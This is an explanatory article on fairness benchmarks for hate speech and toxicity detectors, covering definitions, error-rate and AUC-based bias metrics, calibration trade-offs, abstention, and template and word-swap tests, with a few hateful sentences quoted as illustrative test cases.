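# Fairness benchmarks for hate speech detection, and whether they predict bias in real use

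## What does it mean for a hate speech detector to treat groups unequally?

A hate speech detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is hateful. Social media companies, newspapers with comment sections and forum operators use detectors because people post far more than human moderators can read. Detectors' mistakes affect some groups more than others. Some detectors flag harmless posts because they contain a word such as "gay" or "Muslim", and some miss attacks on particular groups. Researchers measure this unevenness with fairness benchmarks, which are sets of test texts, each labelled for hatefulness and for the group it mentions or attacks. They count a detector's errors for each group and compare the counts.

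The result depends on how the benchmark's builders defined "hateful" and how they decided whether a text related to a group, and neither choice is obvious.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

International human rights law contains no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition, which covers communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. Platforms write their own rules. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of "protected characteristics" such as race, disability or sexual orientation. The two standards largely overlap, but Meta prohibits calling people mentally ill because of their race or religion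 while allowing it on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Under the UN wording, the posts Meta allows would be pejorative language about an identity group. A detector that leaves them up follows Meta's policy but misses hate speech as the UN defines it. The protection gay and transgender people get therefore depends on which standard the detector applies, even if it makes no errors in applying it.

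Offensive language is different from hate speech. Swearing at a referee is offensive but attacks no group, while the claim that an ethnic group is born criminal is hate speech even when it is politely worded.

Many fairness benchmarks measure toxicity, which is a broader category than hate speech. The term comes largely from Jigsaw, a Google unit that built Perspective API, a free service for scoring comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, used nearly the same definition for a test set of almost two million comments. For example, an insult about a bus driver's driving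 is toxic under this definition but is not hate speech.

Researchers often use toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech without mentioning the difference between the two. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern repeatedly in a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective. A gap on a toxicity benchmark is evidence about how a detector handles rudeness in texts that name a group, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the gap carries over to hate speech.

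### From a score to a decision

Most detectors output a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher when the text more closely resembles the abusive examples in the training data. The operator then picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it.

The same detector can show a different pattern of bias across groups depending on the threshold. Slides that Jigsaw presented at Data Council, a conference for data engineers, list toxicity scores for three harmless sentences. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82, a statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags only the festival announcement. At 0.5 it also flags the sentence about transgender people, and at 0.4 it flags all three.

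A score of 0.82 also doesn't mean that the text has an 82% chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's developers normalised its scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in real discussions. Of the ordinary Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues set aside for testing, 9.6% were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also found that researchers chose thresholds such as 0.7 ad hoc, often without reporting them.

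Once a threshold is set, a detector can make two kinds of error. Researchers count these errors against a reference label, which is the label they treat as correct. Suppose someone posts, "My girlfriend and I are the only lesbians in the village and we still lost the pub quiz." The reference label is "not hateful", so flagging the post is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful texts that the detector flags. Someone else posts, "Things go missing ever since that Roma family moved in. It's in their blood." This post is hateful, although it contains no slurs or swearing, so failing to flag it is a false negative. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that the detector misses. When a platform acts on the detector's decisions, false positives lead to over-moderation (acting against legitimate speech) and false negatives lead to under-moderation (failing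 to act against hate). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so no setting is safest for everyone.

Platforms tend to publish error rates with a different denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of all content, harmful or not, about any subject, so a very low overall rate is compatible with a very large gap between groups. If posts that mention a small minority made up one in a thousand of the total, Meta could wrongly remove half of them and the overall rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

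### Mentioned, attacked, speaking or judging

In another invented example, a gay man posts, "Forty years a queer and I still can't cook." The post mentions a group without attacking anyone, and its author belongs to that group. Somebody also has to decide on the reference label, perhaps a paid annotator who knows "queer" only as an insult. "Bias against gay people" means something different depending on whether gay people are the ones mentioned, the ones writing or the ones labeling.

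The most common approach sorts texts by identity mention, meaning any reference to a demographic group, hostile or not. A detector is biased if it makes more errors on texts that mention one group than on texts that mention another. Dixon and colleagues adopted this definition because the text is always available, while information about its author and readers usually is not. The definition is workable, but it oddly counts a straight person's post about a gay film festival as a gay case and excludes a gay person's post about football.

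In a second sense, a detector is biased if it misses attacks on some groups more often than attacks on others. This sense depends on a text's target, the group it attacks, which may not be the only group it mentions. For example, a post demanding that Christians and Muslims unite to drive gay people out of town mentions three groups and attacks one. Bias by mention and bias by target can also produce opposite errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe evidence that Perspective over-flagged LGBTQIA+ content while it under-detected hate against marginalised groups, so the same people may have harmless posts removed and still see the abuse.

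A detector can also be biased by speaker identity, the group the author belongs to, and the words alone may not reveal this. Members of one group might lose more of their legitimate posts than other people do, whatever they write about, for instance because of their dialect. Speaker identity can also change whether a post should count as hate speech. Meta allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way if the intention is clear, and may remove the post if it isn't. A detector that receives only the text has to give the same words the same score whoever wrote them.

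Whether a detector appears to treat groups unequally also depends on who labels the data. If annotators from one group see an attack where annotators from another see a joke, a detector trained on the second group's labels will reproduce their judgments, and a benchmark labeled by the same people will not count this as an error. Borkan and colleagues' method assumes reliable labels, and they wrote that this assumption is significant and fails in some uses.

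A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a detector that ignores identity words entirely scores "I am a gay man" the same as "I am a tall man", so it passes that test of mentions. But it also scores "Send the Poles home" the same as "Send the guests home", so it is likely to miss an attack that depends on the name of the group.

### How an identity word becomes a sign of abuse

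The best-known explanation for false positives on identity mentions comes from Dixon and colleagues' work on an early toxicity model. The model was a small neural network of a kind that predates today's language models, but the mechanism they described is general.

The training set held 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and human raters had labelled each one as toxic or not. People often use identity words as insults. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the toxic share was about the same as in the held-out comments, about 370 of the roughly 640 comments containing the word were toxic, or 58%, compared with under 10% of all comments.

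Training adjusts a model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. When more than half the comments containing a word are labeled toxic, the quickest way to reduce error is to raise the score whenever the word appears. The model could in principle learn to distinguish "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description, but this is harder and requires many harmless examples containing the word, and the training set had few. Toxic comments also tended to be short. The model therefore gave a high score to "I am a gay man", which is short and contains the word "gay".

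This can happen even when the labels are correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page for developers, describes a toxicity model that had the problem even though its builders had audited their labels, because most of the training comments with identity terms really were toxic. The imbalance also differs by word. In the Wikipedia data, "queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times, and "black" barely more frequent, while "heterosexual" was slightly less frequent. The resulting bias probably differs by group as well.

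Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to repair the imbalance. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the most skewed terms, and matched them by length. The spread in false positive rates between identity terms shrank by 29% on their test sentences. Adding the same number of random passages instead increased the spread by 5%, so the improvement came from the balance of examples, not the extra data. On ordinary comments, the model's ability to rank toxic ones above harmless ones hardly changed. This is good evidence that imbalance was a cause, but most of the spread remained, which suggests that there were other causes or that this repair was incomplete. Borkan and colleagues list other possible sources, including the labellers' biases and how comments were selected for labelling.

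### Who runs detectors now

For most of the past decade, the obvious example of a detector in use was Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 and never charged for. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it covered 18 languages, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and served publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to check their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

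Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will offer no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. After the shutdown, researchers will no longer be able to rerun old measurements on the live service.

Several kinds of tool are replacing Perspective. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with a fixed list of thirteen categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that anyone can download, and operators define prohibited content in written instructions. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes discussion software, people asking how to replace Perspective were advised to use a general-purpose language model with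 some automation.

The largest platforms run their own systems, and these are changing quickly. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement in the next few years, reducing the work given to outside contractors. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. By mid-2026 such models had replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relayed a Financial Times story. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed complaints from Meta staff that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and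 take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether the mistakes fall evenly across groups.

Running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically still use small, fast classifiers for most posts and send the difficult cases to a language model, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes. The survey also covers research on older language models, in which some models trained mainly to follow instructions under-reported abuse, while models further trained on human feedback, including GPT-3.5, over-reported it. A detector that uses a language model may be biased in ways that have little to do with how often particular words appear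 in a set of labelled comments.

Users experience the deployed system, which is the detector together with the platform's threshold, rules, human review and appeals. Dixon and colleagues noted early on that the effect of a detector's bias depends on how the detector is used. Suppose a detector scores comments too high when they contain the word "gay". If a website automatically deletes comments that score above a threshold, the detector makes it harder to talk about being gay there. If the website holds every comment for review and moderators start with the highest scores, harmless comments with that word are published sooner and other comments wait longer. If moderators release comments in batches, commenters may notice no difference. The detector would get the same benchmark results in all three cases. It is not yet known whether a gap measured on a test set also exists in real use, with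 the same direction and size.

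## How are group differences in error turned into numbers?

The simplest measure of bias subtracts one group's error rate from another's. Suppose a test set has 150 harmless posts that mention a group, and a detector flags 15 of them. Of the 900 other harmless posts, it flags 27. The false positive rates are 10% and 3%, a gap of 7 percentage points.

These rates come from samples, and another 150 posts of the same kind might have produced 10 false positives or 20. The usual 95% interval around a rate p measured on n posts is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives roughly 5% to 15% for posts about the group and about 2% to 4% for the other posts. The interval for the gap between the two rates is about 2 to 12 points. The detector almost certainly flags harmless posts about the group more often, but this test can't show whether the problem is slight or severe.

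A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of posts, so halving its width takes four times as many posts, and small groups rarely have that many. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) tested detectors on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, the large dataset that Borkan and colleagues released. The sample included 18,217 comments that mentioned no identity and only 83 in the group for mentions of Jewish people.

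### Error rates at one threshold

In the example, moving the threshold might change the counts like this:

| Threshold | Flagged, of 150 about the group | Flagged, of 900 others | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 (2%) | 9 (1%) | 1 point | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 15 (10%) | 27 (3%) | 7 points | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 45 (30%) | 108 (12%) | 18 points | 2.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 widens the difference between the groups' error rates but brings their ratio closer to 1. At a threshold of 0.8, only three posts about the group are still flagged, and the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero.

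A test may cover dozens of identity words, so researchers want one number for all of them. Dixon and colleagues added up how far each word's error rate lies from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the same rates on texts that contain the word t. In the example, the overall false positive rate is 42 out of 1,050, or 4%. The group's rate differs from the overall rate by 6 points and the rate for the other posts differs by 1 point, so the sum is 7 points.

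The sum grows with the number of words, so it can exceed 1 even though no error rate can. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) reported equality differences of 2.77 and 3.51 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. A sum of 2.77 would mean an average deviation of 5.5 percentage points if the test used 50 words, but 28 points if it used 10. The sum also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a word makes the detector too lenient or too strict.

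A detector gets a perfect score of zero if its error rates are the same for every group, even if they are high. Liu and Avci replaced every identity word with the same placeholder. Both equality differences fell to exactly zero on test sentences that differed only in the identity word. But on real Wikipedia comments containing identity words, the detector did worse than before, and missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 8.1% of the total.

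Worst-group accuracy avoids sums and averages by reporting only the group for which the detector does worst:

Worst-group accuracy = the minimum over groups g of P(the decision is correct | g)

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, formed the groups by crossing the reference label with an attribute. For Civil Comments this gave four groups: toxic and harmless comments, each with and without a mention of Christianity. Suppose the running example also includes 50 hateful posts about the group and 100 other hateful posts, of which the detector catches 40 and 80. Its accuracy is then 90% and 97% on the two sets of harmless posts and 80% on both sets of hateful ones. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 80%, and it would not change if the developers eliminated the gap in false positives. The measure is useful for setting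 a minimum standard, but it ignores every difference above the minimum.

### Comparing scores without a threshold

Some websites use scores to sort posts for review and never fix a threshold. Researchers therefore often use AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three hateful posts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.2, the hateful post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Since every pair contains one text of each kind, AUC doesn't depend on how common hate is in the test set.

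Calculating AUC separately for each group can hide an obvious bias. Dixon and colleagues described a hypothetical model that scored comments containing "short" far too high, whether or not they were toxic. Within each group, the model usually ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, so AUC was 0.93 for "short", "average" and "tall". But many harmless comments containing "short" scored higher than toxic comments from the other two groups, so AUC on the combined data was only 0.79.

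Dixon and colleagues' solution was pinned AUC. They mixed texts about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then calculated AUC on the mixture. In the invented example, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, which correctly identified "short" as the group with the problem.

The same team later found a serious flaw in pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed that it is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each type of pair. The harmless text in a pair can come from the group or from the whole set, and so can the toxic text. Each AUC is weighted by the number of pairs of its type, so the weights depend on how many of the group's texts are toxic. If half the texts are toxic in both the group and the whole set, each type counts for a quarter. If two-thirds of the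 group's texts are toxic instead, pairs with a harmless text about the group and a toxic text from the whole set count for only 17%. These are the pairs in which a tendency to false positives lowers the score.

To demonstrate the effect, they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a balanced test set. Pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although both runs used the same early version of Perspective. The bias appeared to shrink because the test set had changed. Researchers still use pinned AUC. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, relied on it for group comparisons and called it "the most reliable scale-invariant metric" for the purpose. When groups in a dataset differ in their share of hateful texts, some of the difference in their pinned AUC will come from that share.

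Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three AUCs, which they reported separately. "Background" means the texts outside the group, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless:

Subgroup AUC = P(a toxic text about the group outscores a harmless text about the group)

BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) = P(a toxic background text outscores a harmless text about the group)

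BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) = P(a toxic text about the group outscores a harmless background text)

In the running example, BPSN AUC compares each of the 150 harmless posts about the group with each of the 100 hateful posts about other things, which makes 15,000 pairs. A low value means that harmless posts about the group often score higher than hateful posts about other things, so false positives are likely at many thresholds. Similarly, a low BNSP AUC means that false negatives are likely.

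These measures change only when texts end up in the wrong order. To pick up smaller shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap (AEG), which compares toxic texts with toxic texts and harmless with harmless:

Positive AEG = ½ − P(a toxic background text outscores a toxic text about the group)

Negative AEG makes the same comparison for harmless texts. Both measures run from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither set of texts tends to score higher, and a positive value means that texts about the group tend to score higher. (The paper also defines the gap as an area, which gives the opposite sign, but its results follow the formula above.) The gap depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. If every harmless text about a group scored 0.21 and every other harmless text scored 0.20, the negative AEG would be at its maximum of 0.5, yet at almost any threshold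 the detector would make the same decision about all of them.

Borkan and colleagues tried all five measures on simulated scores with known faults:

| Simulated fault in the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
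| C. As B, but more of the group's texts are toxic | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D. Much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| E. Toxic and harmless texts poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. More spread out, without overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G. More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The new measures give identical results for B and C, so they pass the test that pinned AUC failed. Only the average equality gaps clearly show the small shift in A, and subgroup AUC is the most informative measure for G.

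None of the five measures detects F. In F, the group's scores vary more than other scores, but their average is the same and a threshold in the middle still works for everyone. Borkan and colleagues say that whether this is a problem depends on the use. It would be a problem for an operator who sets a low threshold to catch more hate, because the harmless posts just above it would mostly be about that group. Comparing false positive rates at the operator's own threshold would reveal this, so measures without a threshold can't fully replace measures with one.

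### Changing only the identity word

A gap between groups may arise because people write different things about them. To isolate the effect of the word itself, researchers swap it and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, measured the average change in score:

Counterfactual token fairness gap for a text x = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

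Here f is the detector's score. One of their models scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. In the running example, swapping the group's name in the 15 wrongly flagged posts would show how many of the flags depend on the name.

Equal scores are not always right, however. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so a detector should score them differently. Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they focused on those. They used only comments of up to ten words because swaps in longer ones often make no sense. The measure also doesn't reflect whether a change in score would change the detector's decision. A change from 0.1 to 0.3 counts ten times as much as a change from 0.49 to 0.51, although only the second crosses a threshold of 0.5.

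Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, counted wrong decisions instead. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of written test cases, each filled in for the same seven groups:

Excess error of group g = the average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups)

Each sentence is scored 1 if the detector gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Comparing groups on matched templates made a large difference for one of the four language models tested, GLM-5.3-Flash. In the ordinary comparison, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, much like the running example. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences about Black people contained slurs the speaker had reclaimed, and HateCheck has such sentences for only some groups. On matched templates, the excess for Black people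 was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

The result was different for false negatives, where two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Because the statements were identical, the composition of the test set can't explain those gaps. Matching also shows that the group's name was not the main reason the models wrongly flagged slurs, but people who use those words about themselves would still lose their posts.

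### Why a detector cannot satisfy every standard

A detector can also be unfair because its scores mean different things for different groups. It is calibrated if 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are hateful, 20% of those it scores at 0.2, and so on. It is equally calibrated across groups if this holds within each group. A simpler version of this test is whether flagged posts are equally likely to be hateful whichever group they mention.

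The detector in the running example does well by that standard. It flags 55 posts about the group, of which 40 (73%) are hateful, and 107 other posts, of which 80 (75%) are hateful, so a moderator would be about right to trust both kinds of flag equally. Suppose the developers then equalize the false positive rates, so that the detector flags 4% of harmless posts of each kind and still catches the same hateful ones. It now flags 46 posts about the group, 87% of them hateful, and 116 others, 69% of them hateful. The error rates match, but a flag is now more likely to be correct on a post about the group than on another post.

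The cause is that 25% of the posts about the group are hateful and only 10% of the others are. If b is the hateful share of all posts in a group, then

odds that a flagged post is hateful = b/(1 − b) × (share of hateful posts flagged)/(share of harmless posts flagged)

Equal error rates make the second factor the same for both groups, so the odds must differ whenever b does.

The same conflict holds for scores. In a calibrated detector, a group's average score equals b. Let m₁ be the average score of the group's hateful posts and m₀ that of its harmless ones. Then b = b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀, so b/(1 − b) = m₀/(1 − m₁). If two groups had equal error rates at every threshold, they would have the same m₁ and m₀, and therefore the same b, unless the detector was perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). An imperfect detector can be calibrated and still have equal error rates at a single threshold, but then the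 chance that a flagged post is hateful will differ between groups with different b, as it does after the repair above.

Real groups do differ in this way. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments were toxic, against 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, describe a related conflict between equal error rates and equal accuracy across groups when detecting which group a post is about. In their example, a detector correctly identifies 80% of the posts about each group and wrongly assigns 30% of other posts to that group. It is 75% accurate for a group that is the subject of half the posts, and 71% accurate for one that is the subject of a tenth. They state that only equal shares or random guessing can avoid the conflict. This is too strong, because a detector that correctly identifies 80%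 and wrongly assigns 20% is 80% accurate for every group. However, few detectors will miss posts about a group at the same rate as they wrongly assign other posts to it.

Mathematics can't settle which standard should be relaxed, because different people experience different failures. Someone whose harmless post is removed is affected by the false positive rate, while a moderator working through a queue notices how many flags are correct. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), written by a product team, compares false positive rates, arguing that calibration doesn't reflect users' experience. It also warns that even this measure leaves a lot of room for choice, since the result depends on how the test data are sampled or generated.

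### Do the measures rank detectors alike?

Different measures often rank detectors differently, so the choice of measure matters. Garg and colleagues compared six versions of a toxicity model. The three whose scores changed least under word swaps also had the smallest gaps between groups in false positive rates, at about 4 points against 6 to 8 for the rest. But the same three had the largest gaps in false negative rates, at 10 to 11 points against about 8, so someone choosing a model by the swap test would have picked one of those that caught attacks least evenly across groups.

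Part of the reason is that some attacks depend on which group is named. The model with the strongest penalty for score changes missed 83 toxic comments that the original model had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these would not be equally toxic if they named a different group. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) similarly reports that training on swapped sentences made scores more even on harmless texts but less even on toxic ones.

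Surana compared standard training with two methods meant to make the model fairer. Reweighting gives more influence to comments from rare groups, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst. Both methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups, and reweighting was best for seven. But at a threshold of 0.5, reweighting widened the error gap for comments mentioning Black people from 17 to 23 points. Standard training also scored no harmless comments about white, Muslim or gay people above 0.99, while the other two methods scored 1.5% to 4.3% of them that high. A platform that automatically removed only posts above 0.99 would therefore do better with standard training, despite its lower BPSN AUC, although the 4.3% seems to be about four comments.

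Surana's results on calibration need more caution. The standard model was well calibrated overall but worse for every identity group, with the largest gap for the 83 comments about Jewish people. The measure, expected calibration error, sorts scores into 15 bins and averages the absolute difference between each bin's scores and the share of its comments that are toxic. Because the differences are absolute, chance errors can't cancel out, so small groups look badly calibrated even when they are not. The gaps grow almost steadily as the groups get smaller, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from sample size. Reweighting tripled the gap for mentions of white people, from 0.08 to 0.23, and this result is more convincing because both figures come from the same comments.

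Easier-to-compute substitutes for these measures have done poorly. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether a detector's reliance on identity words, as estimated by tools that explain its decisions, could identify the fairest model. Average reliance was better than chance at ranking models by how much their output changed when the group changed, but differences in reliance between groups were no better than chance at predicting gaps in false positive or false negative rates.

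In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) ranked 11 models by accuracy and by uncertainty about the labels that different groups of annotators had chosen. They report no correlation between the two. This is weak evidence because they used a t-test, which compares averages and doesn't measure correlation, and 11 models is a small sample even for the right test.

### Does it help to let an unsure detector abstain?

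An operator can let a detector decide only the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works if most errors occur when the detector is unsure. Suppose that in the running example the detector sends a person a tenth of the harmless posts about the group and a tenth of the other harmless posts. These include 20 of the 27 other posts it would have wrongly flagged, but only 3 of the 15 about the group, because it is confident in its wrong decisions on the remaining 12. On the posts the detector still decides, the false positive rate is 8.9% for posts about the group and 0.9% for other posts. Both rates have fallen, but the ratio between them has risen from 3 to 10.

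Jones and colleagues found this pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Abstaining raised average accuracy in all five, but on Civil Comments, accuracy for the worst group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. In one set of photographs, it fell steadily as the model abstained more. The researchers also compared each model with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions but distributed them without regard to group. The real models were less accurate for the worst group, so abstention mainly helped groups that were already doing well.

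Surana's standard model cut its overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75% when it classified only the 70% of comments on which it was most confident. The gap with the background error rate nearly vanished for comments mentioning men or women. For comments mentioning white people, it fell from 20 points to 11, and some of the remaining errors were anti-racist comments misclassified with high confidence. Surana concludes that abstention is unfair. In percentage points, though, abstention reduced the error rate for comments mentioning white people more than it reduced the background rate. The unfairness is in the ratio between the two rates, which rose from about four or five to more than ten.

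The two studies report opposite results for group DRO as a remedy. Jones and colleagues found that after training with group DRO, abstention improved accuracy for every group. In Surana's experiment, the error rate after group DRO training rose as the model abstained on more comments. Surana's version balanced many more groups, and comments that mention no identity still received 83% of the weight, which the method is supposed to shift towards the groups where the model performs worst. The failure may therefore reflect one unsuccessful training run more than a general problem with the method.

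Language models vary widely in how well their reported confidence indicates whether their answers are correct. For two of the four models that Wang and Song tested, it was a good guide. A third, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, reported confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes, so a rule that sent only its low-confidence answers to a person would catch few of its mistakes. No model reported consistently lower confidence for mistakes about one group than for mistakes about another, and Wang and Song concluded that a confidence threshold would not close the gap in missed attacks on women.

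## How are synthetic tests built, and what do they isolate?

A synthetic test consists of texts written or generated for testing. The builders choose every text, so they can include as many harmless sentences about a small group as they need and use the same sentences for every group. If a detector then makes more errors for one group, the reason can't be that people post different things about it. But real users may never post anything like the test sentences.

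### Sentences with a blank

The simplest method is to fill in templates, which are sentences with a blank for the name of a group. Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless templates such as "___ people are just like everyone else" and toxic ones such as "I hate all ___", then filled each with many identity terms, producing about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Borkan and colleagues, who reused the set, counted 50 identity terms, which is roughly 1,540 sentences per term.

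Each sentence takes its reference label from its template, so nobody has to label all 77,000 individually. But the labels mark toxicity, not hate speech. For example, in one template labeled toxic, the speaker names their own identity and then insults the reader, without attacking any group.

The set also gives less precise results than its size suggests. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) used five templates from a later version, and one of them, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]", produced about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. A detector that mishandles this pattern for one group will probably do so thousands of times, so a confidence interval that treats every sentence as an independent observation will be far too narrow.

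Even so, templates can expose a severe bias. Borkan and colleagues used the set to compare two versions of Perspective's toxicity model. For the word "homosexual", the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The AUC rose to 0.91 in the sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. Borkan and colleagues concluded that such simple sentences are best at revealing very large differences tied to particular words. A list of words will also miss mentions of a group that use other terms, such as "same-sex marriage".

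### What swapping one word can show

If a detector scores "My neighbour is Christian" at 0.1 and "My neighbour is Muslim" at 0.6, the changed word must have caused the difference, because the detector receives only the text and the rest of the text is identical. Comparing real posts wouldn't show this, because posts that mention Muslims might be angrier on average or more often about war. Swapping a word works like a controlled experiment, and it has an advantage over most of them because the same detector can score both versions of a sentence, while a patient in a drug trial can't both take the drug and not take it.

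*CS Comps Replication*, a student project at Carleton College, found almost the same gap in scores between "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" as Garg and colleagues had. "Some people are black" scored 0.47, and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.02.

The argument depends on the swap changing the group and nothing else that matters. It can fail in several ways:

| Original | After the swap | What goes wrong |
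|---|---|---|
| The bride wore white. | The bride wore black. | The words refer to colours, so the pair compares dresses and not groups. |
| My Catholic grandmother never misses Mass. | My Buddhist grandmother never misses Mass. | The second sentence is implausible, and the detector may react to its oddness. |
| You throw like a boy. | You throw like a girl. | The second sentence is a familiar put-down of girls, so the two may deserve different scores. |

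The last problem is the most serious for a fairness test, because a detector that scores both sentences correctly will look biased. Garg and colleagues avoided many such cases by swapping words only in harmless comments, but they pointed out that some remain. For example, a harmless comment that refers to "black power" is likely to become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

Swaps can also miss a bias that several groups share. If a detector scores every mention of a religion too high, replacing "Jewish" with "Hindu" will barely change the score. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports a result that fits this. Perspective's toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 when the researchers swapped words, and by 0.15 when a language model rewrote the text more freely. For texts about Judaism, word swaps lowered the score by only 0.04. The evidence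 is weak because there were only ten such pairs, and a free rewrite may change a text's tone as well as the group. A simple precaution is to include a version that names no group, such as "My neighbour is tall".

### What happens when the wording changes

A swap shows the effect of a word in one sentence. If the effect is much the same in other sentences, a few templates are enough. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by rewording their five templates in 43 ways while trying to keep the meaning, such as by changing "is a" to "can be described as a" or adding an exclamation mark. Other language researchers reviewed the new versions and voted on which to keep. The team then ran the original and reworded templates through a detector trained on Wikipedia comments.

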